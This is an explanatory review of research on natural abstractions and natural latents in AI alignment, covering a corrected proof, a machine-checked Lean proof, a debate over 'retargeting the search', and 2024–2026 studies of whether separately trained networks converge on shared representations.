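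The first stage depended on a separate result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which was supposed to show that the random draw increases the other redundancy error at most ninefold. In their proof, Wentworth and Lorell mixed the latent with a constant, which shrinks all the errors by the same factor. They then replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with an ordinary squared distance, a good approximation when two sets of probabilities are nearly the same.

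In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who were working through the proof for a project at the research group Dovetail, found that this approximation was invalid. It requires the ratio between corresponding probabilities to be close to 1, and the trick doesn't change that ratio. For example, if an outcome has a probability of 0.1 under one model and 0.4 under the other, shrinking both a thousandfold gives 0.0001 and 0.0004, which are almost equal in absolute terms but still differ by a factor of four.

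Gillen and Harwood discovered the mistake through a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. One of them had spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before taking the counterexample seriously. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples and dismissed them as rounding errors. Further work produced cases in which the ratio had no upper limit, so a larger constant could not fix the result. In their running updates, Wentworth and Lorell put a probability of more than 80% on "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

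On 31 October, Lorell proved a version of the missing step with a different measure of error, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. It compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½·D(P‖M) + ½·D(Q‖M)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence can become very large if one model gives almost no probability to an outcome that is possible under the other, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit. Its square root also behaves like a distance, in that a direct route is never longer than a detour, so errors can be added step by step. With this measure, the random draw satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and each of its other errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors.

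Lorell did not know whether the whole theory should switch to the new measure, and he had not restored the conclusion about deterministic latents. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* still treated that conclusion as a conjecture.

The translation theorem was unaffected because it does not use the failed step. But Wentworth and Lorell had written the September paper believing that they lost no generality by considering only deterministic latents, and they had no proof of this for almost a year.

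### A proof that nobody has explained

On 11 August 2026, Lorell published a new proof. He had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The theorem is that, in any system with two finite observations, if a stochastic latent has errors that add up to ε, there is a deterministic latent whose errors add up to at most C·ε, where C is the same constant for all such systems.

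Lorell proved this for C = 1771. Contributors lowered C to 698 and later reported 96. Numerical searches had suggested that the true value was about 1.84, but one contributor argued that it must be at least 1.948.

The size of the constant determines whether the theorem is useful in practice. In the earlier example of two batches of 25 flips, the identity of the coin has a total error of about 0.0034 bits as a stochastic latent. With C = 1771, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 6 bits. That guarantee is useless, because a latent that contains no information has an error of only about 1 bit in this example. With C = 96 the limit is 0.33 bits, and with C = 2 it would be 0.007 bits.

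The new result seems much more secure than the old one. Another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before Lorell published, and showed that Lorell's proof also established that version. This addressed a common worry about AI-written proofs, that the computer may have verified a statement slightly different from the intended one.

The theorem limits only the total error. A commenter's AI model found a counterexample to a stricter version, under which the deterministic latent's mediation error could not exceed the original latent's. In the counterexample, one observation is a coin flip and the other is a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent can reveal the flip a random 1% of the time, which lowers the mediation error slightly while adding little to the other errors. A deterministic latent can't do this, because it must reveal the flip either always or never.

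Lorell considered the machine-checked proof too ugly to write out in words. In 2025, he and Wentworth had valued their failed proof partly for its new insights into natural latents. The machine-checked proof has yet to provide any, but Lorell hoped that a simpler version would. One person who worked on lowering the constant enjoyed the challenge but doubted that the problem was particularly important to the wider program.

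### The December 2025 update

By then, Wentworth and Lorell had moved most of their effort elsewhere. In the December 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that natural latents were arguably "the first core mathematical piece of the future theory", and that he and Lorell were mainly looking for the next "foothold". He called this work "very exploratory" and did not yet know what they would find.

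He divided the remaining work into two lines, much as he had in 2023. The "territory-first" line looks for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries useful to any observer, as chaos does in a gas. In the "mind-first" line, researchers would train several kinds of neural network on data from the physical world and look for general laws about how the networks come to represent patterns in the data. They could then use those laws to read natural abstractions out of a network without first knowing what a natural abstraction is.

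Most of the program's results belong to the first line. Besides the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, Wentworth listed ways to divide a large summary into parts, such as the separate wires and transistors of a circuit, and to sort things into groups, as the customer and the bartender did with drinks. He named four gaps:

- *String diagrams.* Engineers and scientists often draw a system as boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram. Wentworth wants to know why this format is so common, and whether it can represent every natural abstraction.
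- *Representation.* Natural latents specify what information a summary must contain, but not the form in which to store it.
- *High-level laws.* The theory may identify the right variables for a system, but not the equations that connect them.
- *Filling in the details.* Someone who knows a gas's temperature still can't generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one small region. They would first need a realistic arrangement at its boundary, and Wentworth doesn't know how to produce one.

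One commenter suggested that people draw string diagrams only of simple systems because they can follow only a few interacting causes at once. Nobody has a diagram that explains why methanol freezes at −98°C and not at −96°C, because it would need far too many arrows. A computer can calculate the answer by simulating the molecules, and textbooks describe the simulation program because people can follow its structure. If the commenter is right, string diagrams reflect human memory more than the world, and a mind with a larger memory might not use them, which would be a problem for the program. Another commenter thought that rougher explanations were possible, for example of why the freezing point is −98°C and not −108°C.

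### How networks learn

Wentworth said that the mind-first line was much less developed. He still considered singular learning theory, or something like it, "probably a necessary foundational tool", but he did not think it explained how a network represents its environment. Another possible tool was the commutative diagram, which shows that two sequences of steps lead to the same result. When applied to neural networks, such diagrams have some surprising approximate solutions, including networks in which only a few units are active at a time.

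A commenter thought he was probably wrong about singular learning theory. In its basic form, the theory describes a learner that considers every possible setting of a network's parameters at once. Real training starts from one setting and can find only solutions it can reach through a series of small improvements.

Suppose a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all of them are in place. The commenter estimated that training would need a number of steps proportional to about e^(1000c), where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the same solution in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the figure falls to about e^(50c). With c = 0.1, for example, the first figure is about 10⁴³ and the second is about 150. The commenter had not fully worked out the mathematics or tested the estimate. But if the argument is broadly right, the concepts a network learns depend on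 the order in which it can learn them as well as on the structure of the world. Two networks in the same environment might then end up with different concepts because they learned in different orders.

### Doubts about the pace and the theory

The update gives no new odds and no target date. In December 2021, Wentworth had privately expected the core theory to take about three years. Four years later, he described natural latents as the first piece of that theory. A commenter asked how Wentworth's forecast for AI had changed, and suggested that AI might keep improving but still take about five years before it could improve itself.

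The commenter who had found progress too slow for Wentworth's stated timetable also called the theory too simple and probably useless. The one who had made the comparison with a strong economy agreed, and thought natural latents amounted to understanding "some extremely toy cases a bit better". This second commenter estimated that 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to understanding concepts as Wentworth and Lorell, and might have lowered the estimate to 1,000 but not to 100. On this view, too much work remains for a definitive theory to be near.

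The first commenter strongly disagreed with that number and ranked Wentworth's writing third in the philosophy of alignment, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The second would also have put him in the top ten for his understanding of alignment. Both critics thought highly of Wentworth's general thinking but doubted that his mathematics had brought a theory of concepts much closer. The result, though small, could still be an important first step. The most direct answer to the critics would have been to use it to find a human concept inside a network, which Wentworth and Lorell had not yet done.

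### Whether anyone could replace a mind's goal

The longest exchange was about retargeting the search, the proposal to give an AI a new goal by editing its internal planning process. The first critic thought that some human concepts, such as love and humour, depend on the kind of mind a person has, so an AI might not form them naturally. The critic also thought that the AI's values would need to develop as people's values do when they learn more and reflect. Developers might therefore have to aim the AI at something like "what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer", which the critic doubted was a simple natural abstraction. One reply was that building an AI with a human-like mind might give it the right concepts, but would not make it any easier to point the AI at them.

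The second critic thought the proposal made no sense, because a mind's values are spread throughout it as habits, principles and drives. The critic imagined trying to edit a person so that their goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, print the proof on every planet in the galaxy and then destroy all intelligent life. This goal is much simpler to state than human values, but no small edit to a brain seemed likely to produce it.

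Another commenter defended the idea by pointing to how people ordinarily think. People can ask what they would do if they had completely different goals, and the plans they come up with are almost as good as the ones they make for themselves. They also solve hard problems by breaking them into smaller ones, which means constantly aiming the same abilities at new targets. Someone who could control that process might be able to aim those abilities at any target they chose.

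The critic accepted this for ten minutes of work but not for a lifetime. As a test case, the critic asked whether a small edit could make a clever person, alone on an island with plenty of food, spend much of the next 50 years on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later the person would ask why they were doing this. An edit that stopped them from asking would probably also damage the open-ended curiosity they needed to solve the problem.

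The critic considered two ways around this. One was to plant false memories of a reward for solving the problem, but anyone who could make the reward believable could probably offer a real one. The other was to make the person fascinated by the problem, which might work for a mathematician who already knew the subject, but not for a problem unrelated to anything the person cared about. After a few hours' thought, the critic became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, provided that losing about nine-tenths of the person's effort was acceptable.

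In a narrower version of the proposal, researchers might still be able to aim a capable system at a limited task for a limited time, which could be useful if the task were alignment research. Wentworth hoped to give an AI a lasting goal, which requires more, and none of the commenters had a way to do it. The evidence also came entirely from imagined human cases, and an AI's planning may be more or less separate from its values than a person's.

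### Work by other researchers

Other people working on the program have mostly checked and extended its mathematics. Besides Gillen and Harwood's correction, one reader rewrote the proof of the translation theorem using only information theory, and another used language models to extend Lorell's 2026 result to any number of observations.

*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proposes a simpler way to search for natural latents by computer. The goal is to find a latent that contains as little information as possible while maximizing the total of its information about each observation. In the three-bit example, S takes 1 bit to store and gives 1 bit about each observation, for a total of 2. Adding A would take another bit of storage but add only 1 bit to the total. These quantities should be easier to calculate than the mediation and redundancy errors, but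 they still require good estimates of mutual information, which are hard to get for large systems.

Another proposal addresses information that only some parts of a system share. Suppose a third observation, C, is unrelated to the other two. A latent over all three must include S to explain why the first two agree, but nobody can learn S from C. Under the 2025 definition, the three observations therefore have no natural latent, even though S is as useful as before. A reader of the August 2025 proof suggested recording which groups of observations determine each latent. Researchers could then treat those latents as new observations and look for more abstract ones.

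The alignment theorist Sam Eisenstat has developed a similar theory called *condensation*. It treats concepts as a way to file information so that a mind can answer a question without reading everything it knows. Each latent variable is filed under the set of observations it helps to explain. In the example, S is filed under the first two observations, A under the first, B under the second and C under the third. To reconstruct the first observation, you would read only S and A, a total of 2 bits, which is the minimum possible. Condensation can therefore describe a system in which different parts share different things, as they usually do in the world, whereas a single natural latent has to be present in every part.

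A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents appeared in March 2026. The two theories have much the same purpose, so researchers could use each to check the other. If both picked out the same variables in a real dataset or network, that would be better evidence that those variables are natural than either theory could give alone.

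## 2024 to 2026: Whether separately trained AI models learn the same representations

In April 2021, Wentworth planned to test the convergence sub-claim by training AI models in a simulated world and looking inside them for abstractions he already knew. Researchers outside the program studied a similar question by comparing existing networks trained on real photographs and text.

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Researchers can compare two networks by checking whether inputs with similar representations in one also have similar representations in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists usually differ in length and numbers in the same position are unrelated.

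### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and with different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. A photograph and a caption are like two shadows of the same scene, so a network trained only on photographs and one trained only on text might both learn about the scene itself.

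They measured the similarity of a vision network and a language model as follows:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions.
2. For each image, find the ten other images whose representations in the vision network are closest to it.
3. For its caption, find the ten closest captions in the language model.
4. Count how many of the ten appear in both lists, divide by ten, and average the result over all the images.

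Identical representations score 1, and two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance. Each layer of a network has its own representation, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the best match.

They first used the measure to compare 78 vision networks on 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each network on 19 image-classification tasks. Networks that did well on many of these tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker networks differed more from one another.

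Huh and colleagues then compared three families of language model with five kinds of vision network. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision network trained on images and their captions. But the best score was only 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

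In these results on convergence, the trend matters more to Wentworth's case than the level of similarity. The AI systems that worry him would be much more capable than those of 2024, so his case would be stronger if more capable networks resembled one another more closely. Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

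They also proved a result for an idealised world made of separate events. Each kind of observation, such as a picture or a sentence, is a perfect code for the event, so no two events look alike and nothing is lost. A network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Its best representation f satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ) + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If two events each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%, for example, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50. A perfect code doesn't change any of these probabilities. A network that sees pictures of the events and one that reads sentences about them must therefore arrive at the same products, up to a constant, and so place the same events close together.

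Wentworth's reviewers had complained in 2023 that nobody had proved that different minds learn the same abstractions. This theorem proves it for one type of learner, but its assumptions are very strong. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that images and text can't always convey the same information. For example, no picture fully conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no description fully conveys a solar eclipse. When they replaced short captions with more detailed ones, agreement between the language and vision networks rose, as one would expect if missing information had reduced it. The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the representation, so it doesn't support abstractability.

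### Translation without matching examples

An embedding model turns a passage of text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could learn to translate one model's lists into another's without being trained on both models' lists for the same passage.

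This is possible only if the two sets of lists have a similar and distinctive shape. In the same way, someone could line up two unlabelled star charts of the same sky, one of them rotated, by matching their constellations. But if the stars formed a perfectly even disc, every rotation would fit equally well.

For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues gave the first model a million short passages and the second a million different ones. They trained a translator together with a second network, which learned to distinguish translated lists from real ones. The translator had to produce lists that the second network would mistake for real ones, recover the original list after translating it there and back, and roughly preserve the distances between passages.

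They then tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192. A translation counted as correct if the right passage was closer to it than any of the others. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 tries. Some of the results were:

| Models | Same underlying network design? | Correct without translation | Correct after translation | Correct on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | No | 0% | 99% | 60% |
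| GTE to Granite | No | 0% | 95% | 9% |
| GTR to E5 | No | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three rows are good evidence for convergence among text models. A fairly ordinary network learned to convert between these models' representations without being given any matching pairs, although the 2023 reviewers had warned that two minds might store the same information in forms that nobody could convert into each other.

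The last row is much weaker evidence because GTE, Stella and E5 all started from BERT, an older language model, and the right passage was nearly always the closest even without translation. The method also depends on familiar material. The translators were trained on search questions and Wikipedia passages, and most of those that connected different designs did poorly on the medical records. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

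An alignment researcher would face a harder problem than translating between embedding models. Those models had all learned to place similar texts together, whereas a person and an AI might learn the concept of honesty in quite different ways. Also, a correct translation only finds the matching list of numbers for a whole passage, and doesn't identify which part of the list represents honesty.

### Similarity that arises by chance

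Two studies re-tested the Platonic hypothesis in 2026. The first, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić), found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is width, the number of values in each representation. Suppose two networks produce random numbers for n images, with d₁ values per image in one network and d₂ in the other. Each value in the first network will have a small accidental covariance with each value in the second. The squared covariances of all d₁·d₂ pairs add up to about d₁·d₂/(n − 1). With 1,024 values in each network and 1,024 images, the total is about 1,025 instead of zero. Measures that combine all these covariances, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), therefore make wide networks look more alike than they are.

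The other cause is depth, because reporting only the best match between layers favours deep networks. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, and the best of 2,304 random scores will usually be higher than the best of 144. More capable networks tend to be both wider and deeper, which could make similarity appear to rise with capability.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that images no longer matched them, and repeating the entire comparison many times. They took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded and used it as the new zero:

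corrected score = (original score − τ) / (1 − τ)

Scores below τ count as zero. For example, if the original score is 0.30 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.07.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using the same 1,024 images as the 2024 study. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's ability. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another measure of overall shape. The neighbour score barely changed, and its correlation stayed near 0.85, because the chance of sharing a neighbour depends on the number of images and not on the width of the network.

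Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how far apart they are. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, so their result is better read as a lack of good evidence for overall convergence than as proof against it. Huh and colleagues had relied most on the agreement about which inputs are close together, and that finding held up.

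### Neighbours in a larger collection

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned the neighbour score. In a collection of 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have no close match, so both networks pick other vehicles. In a collection of millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

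To test this, they kept the original 1,024 images and captions as the starting points and searched for neighbours in much larger collections:

| Size of collection | Share of the 10 nearest neighbours that match | Share of single nearest neighbours that match |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

A larger collection makes agreement harder for any two networks, but agreement stayed much higher between networks of the same kind than between networks of different kinds. When Koepke and colleagues compared two vision networks or two language models in the larger collections, the scores were between 0.35 and 0.62.

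Agreement between images and text also stayed steady when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. In the largest collection, this meant about 150,000 neighbours for each image. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the 2024 study had measured this broad kind of agreement. The agreement that survived in the study by Gröger and colleagues was also of this kind.

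The finding that better language models agree more with vision networks was also less secure. In a collection of a million images, better language models no longer agreed more with the vision network about the ten nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including recent ones. Agreement levelled off as the models' scores rose on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, instead of following the 2024 trend. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to predicting ordinary text. They compared the language models with only one family of vision networks, which may have limited the agreement, although it levelled off with all four sizes of network in that family.

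Missing information in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Agreement between vision and language networks improved until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. On a measure that ranks every pair of images by similarity, it reached only 51 to 58% of the agreement between two vision networks. But six language models ordered the descriptions within each kind of object almost identically. Both types of network contain the fine detail but organise it differently.

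This damages the Platonic hypothesis more than Wentworth's, which is about summaries that leave out most of the detail. If a vision network and a language model both separate cars from dogs, but one sorts cars by pose and the other by manufacturer, they may still share the concept "car". The two models also observe different things, since few captions mention pose, and the natural latents theorem applies only to minds that observe the same things.

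The result is less reassuring for retargeting the search. Steiner objected in 2022 that natural abstractions may have many near-duplicates, and agreement between images and text was weakest for close distinctions.

### Similarity scores and natural latents

None of these four studies measured mediation or redundancy, the two conditions that define a natural latent, and a similarity score can't substitute for measuring them. Two networks that each stored every pixel of every image would have exactly the same neighbours, and so a score of 1, although neither had summarised anything. A perfect score would therefore be evidence for convergence but not for abstractability.

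Two networks could also score close to zero even though they share a natural latent. If both have a variable for "car" but the rest of their representations encode different details, those details may determine which images are closest.

A direct test would start with one candidate variable inside a trained network, such as one that seems to represent the presence of a car. Researchers would divide each photograph into two groups of patches, then estimate how much information the groups still share once the variable is known and how well each group alone determines the variable. If the groups shared little remaining information and each nearly determined the variable, the 2025 theorem would imply that the same variable must exist in any other network that makes the same predictions and whose internal state makes the two groups independent. Researchers could then look for the variable in such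 a network.

Estimating the probabilities is the hard part, and it had also been an obstacle to calculating natural latents by redrawing. The similarity studies need only distances between lists of numbers, so they avoid this problem and can cover hundreds of pairs of networks. For the same reason, they can't distinguish a shared summary from shared detail.

### Comparisons with people

Agreement between AI models does not establish the human-compatibility sub-claim, which is that people use the same summaries. Huh and colleagues cited earlier studies that found that the internal states of vision networks resembled brain activity, and that the networks' judgments of which images were alike resembled people's. They suggested that brains and networks face much the same problem of extracting structure from pictures, sounds and text.

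They also ran a small test of their own with colours. They measured how similar colours are to one another in language models trained only on text, and estimated the same similarities from how often colours appear near each other in photographs. Both gave roughly the same arrangement as a standard colour scale designed to match human perception, so the language models had learned something about how colours look to people.

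The colour test supports human-compatibility for one simple concept, but the text came from people who could see. Human colour vision also depends on three types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, and an animal with different cells would perceive different similarities between colours. The match with human colours may therefore partly reflect how human eyes work.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derived predictions about the brain from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains and AI models are both approaching the same representation of reality, models should match recordings of brain activity better when they are larger, are trained on a wider range of tasks, or learn from several kinds of data instead of one.

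Such a pattern would be more direct evidence about human-compatibility than a comparison of two AI models. But training data could also explain it. Larger models usually learn from more human writing and images, and earlier work cited by Huh and colleagues found that training data has a large effect on how well a network matches the brain. To separate the effects of model size and data, researchers would need to vary each while keeping the other fixed.

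*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and concluded that they represent their inputs in similar ways but reason differently. It likened them to mammals, whose brains process the first stages of vision in much the same way but differ greatly in how they plan and move. This difference matters for retargeting the search, which would require developers to find both a concept and the process that plans around it.

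### Common data and common design

Most of the models in these studies learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. Agreement between a vision network and a language model may therefore reflect what people photograph and write about, so it is weak evidence that a model trained on different data would learn the same representations.

A reader who commented on Wentworth's plan in 2021 had already described how this could happen. Training a network to predict the English captions of pictures strongly pushes it to learn the concepts that English speakers use. The reader saw this as a reason for optimism, because AI developers can choose the training data. Choosing data this way would be useful for alignment, but it would work even if the concepts were natural only to people.

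Sharing a network design can also make models' representations similar. According to *Convergence Without Understanding*, untrained language models with random settings were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA similarity of 0.864 compared with 0.612. This is likely because an untrained network largely preserves similarities already present in its input, such as two sentences having many words in common. Some of both scores may also be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA. A high score between two trained models therefore can't be attributed entirely to what they learned about the world.

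Huh and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. AI systems could converge even if very different minds are possible, because researchers often try to build systems that think like people and favour designs that run well on existing hardware. Huh and colleagues also expected their argument to hold only for systems that do many tasks well, since a narrow system may do better with shortcuts.

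Stronger evidence would come from systems with less in common, such as networks that learn from radar, from a physical simulation, or by acting. A simulation would be especially useful because researchers could make sure that nothing in it reflected human choices about what to record. Training networks on a simulation would also resemble the convergence experiment that Wentworth proposed in 2021. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

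Researchers also disagree about what the models are converging towards, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes. The paper adds that a similarity score depends on the test images as well as the networks. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical difficulty called the disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state becomes active for dogs and also for wolves seen from far away. It might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent "dog or distant wolf". Even a perfect similarity score between two networks that share this state would not show which it represents. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses the state in a task. The answer could matter a great deal for alignment, because a system with the second concept would be applying it correctly when it treated a distant wolf as a dog.

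### Whether abstractions depend on the observer

A deeper objection is that a good summary is always good for a particular kind of observer. The reader who distinguished the useful abstraction hypothesis from the unique abstraction hypothesis in 2021 noted that rival schools within a single science describe the same facts in different terms. Even perfect agreement among existing models would not refute this objection, because training on the same data may have led them to one useful set of concepts when other sets would have served equally well.

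The reader did not think alignment needed uniqueness. If human concepts were among an AI's many useful concepts, researchers could search for them. They would need a good method for checking whether a concept matches a human one, and a list of candidates short enough to search.

A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 postmortem pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a precise concept of temperature, pressure or entropy. If people with modern brains have existed for 200,000 years, they lacked these concepts for 99.8% of that time. But they did learn them eventually, which is all the hypothesis requires. Such a weak requirement makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an AI that lacks a human concept might not have needed it yet.

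In February 2024, Martín Soto published a discussion with Wentworth on LessWrong, titled *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Two years later, a critic of both Wentworth's hypothesis and the Platonic representation hypothesis argued at greater length that abstractions depend on the observer, beginning with Wentworth's example of a gas.

To calculate the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into small cells and count them. Physicists choose the size of the cells, and a different size gives a different entropy. The critic argued that the high-level description therefore comes partly from the physicist. Temperature raises a further problem, because a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can have the same temperature even though nothing similar is happening inside them.

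In the December 2025 update of his plan, Wentworth answers that the summary is a property of the gas. He says that after a short period of chaotic motion, the summary is the same for a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

Wentworth has the better argument on this point. Defining the energy of a gas doesn't require choosing a cell size, and energy is conserved whatever the observer is interested in. But his answer holds only after that short time, and the length of time that matters depends on the observer, even though the laws of physics determine which summary suits each length. Someone who wants to know what the gas will do in the next thousandth of a second may need the pressure at each point, because sound waves have not yet died away. An animal that navigates by echoes would need information about those waves.

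The critic's second argument is that physics consists of separate theories for different scales, which don't always fit together. For example, physicists can treat light as rays or as waves. Where many rays meet, as in the bright curves at the bottom of a swimming pool, the ray theory wrongly predicts infinite brightness. The wave theory predicts the brightness correctly, but physicists still use the pattern of rays to understand the result. Minds that work at different scales might likewise form concepts that don't translate neatly into one another.

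Wentworth and Lorell had used Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity as an example of continuity between theories. The critic replied that physicists had to rewrite Newton's theory in a new mathematical form before they could state precisely how it follows from Einstein's. Still, both theories use the concepts of planets and orbits, and an engineer who knew only one theory could discuss an orbit with an engineer who knew only the other.

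The critic's third argument is that instruments record the world from a human point of view. A camera records the light that human eyes can see, and a microphone records the range that human ears can hear. According to the critic, a system that learned from every kind of data at once, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would have a broader collection but still a human point of view, because people designed all these instruments and decided where to point them.

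Wentworth gave a partial answer to this in 2023, arguing that the local structure of space favours some descriptions over others for any observer. A camera sensitive to ultraviolet would record different colours in a forest, but the trees would still be separate, solid objects that stay in one place. This argument supports convergence for physical objects, but much less for concepts like "weed" or "furniture", which depend on what people want from plants and rooms.

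The critic accepted that current AI models converge and expected this to continue as long as they learn from human data. The disagreement is about how far to rely on this convergence. The shared concepts should survive a change of training method if the world itself produces them, but if they come from human data, a system that learns mostly from its own experiments might gradually acquire concepts that people don't have.

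### Love and humour

The objection is strongest for concepts about people's inner lives, such as love and humour, which one critic of Wentworth's December 2025 update used as examples. An AI that never finds anything funny has no obvious reason to distinguish funny remarks from others.

Wentworth's 2021 reply to a similar objection also applies here. People's reactions are part of the world, and a system that predicts people has to track those reactions. To continue a comedy script, a language model has to predict which line will get a laugh, whether or not it feels amusement. On this view, humour summarises many facts about an audience, much as temperature summarises many facts about a gas.

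This is a good reason to expect a capable model to have some concept of humour, but a weaker reason to expect that concept to stay accurate in new situations. A person judges an unfamiliar joke with the same kind of mind that determined which earlier jokes were funny, while the AI has to extrapolate from examples. The difference matters most for values, which also change as people reflect. A model could predict today's moral judgements almost perfectly and still be wrong about what people would conclude after another century of argument.

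Wentworth was much less confident that human values are natural abstractions than that trees and other people are, and the outside experiments support a similar division. Their best results concern whether two models group the same pictures or passages of text together. None of the experiments tests whether two minds would apply a concept like fairness to a new case in the same way.
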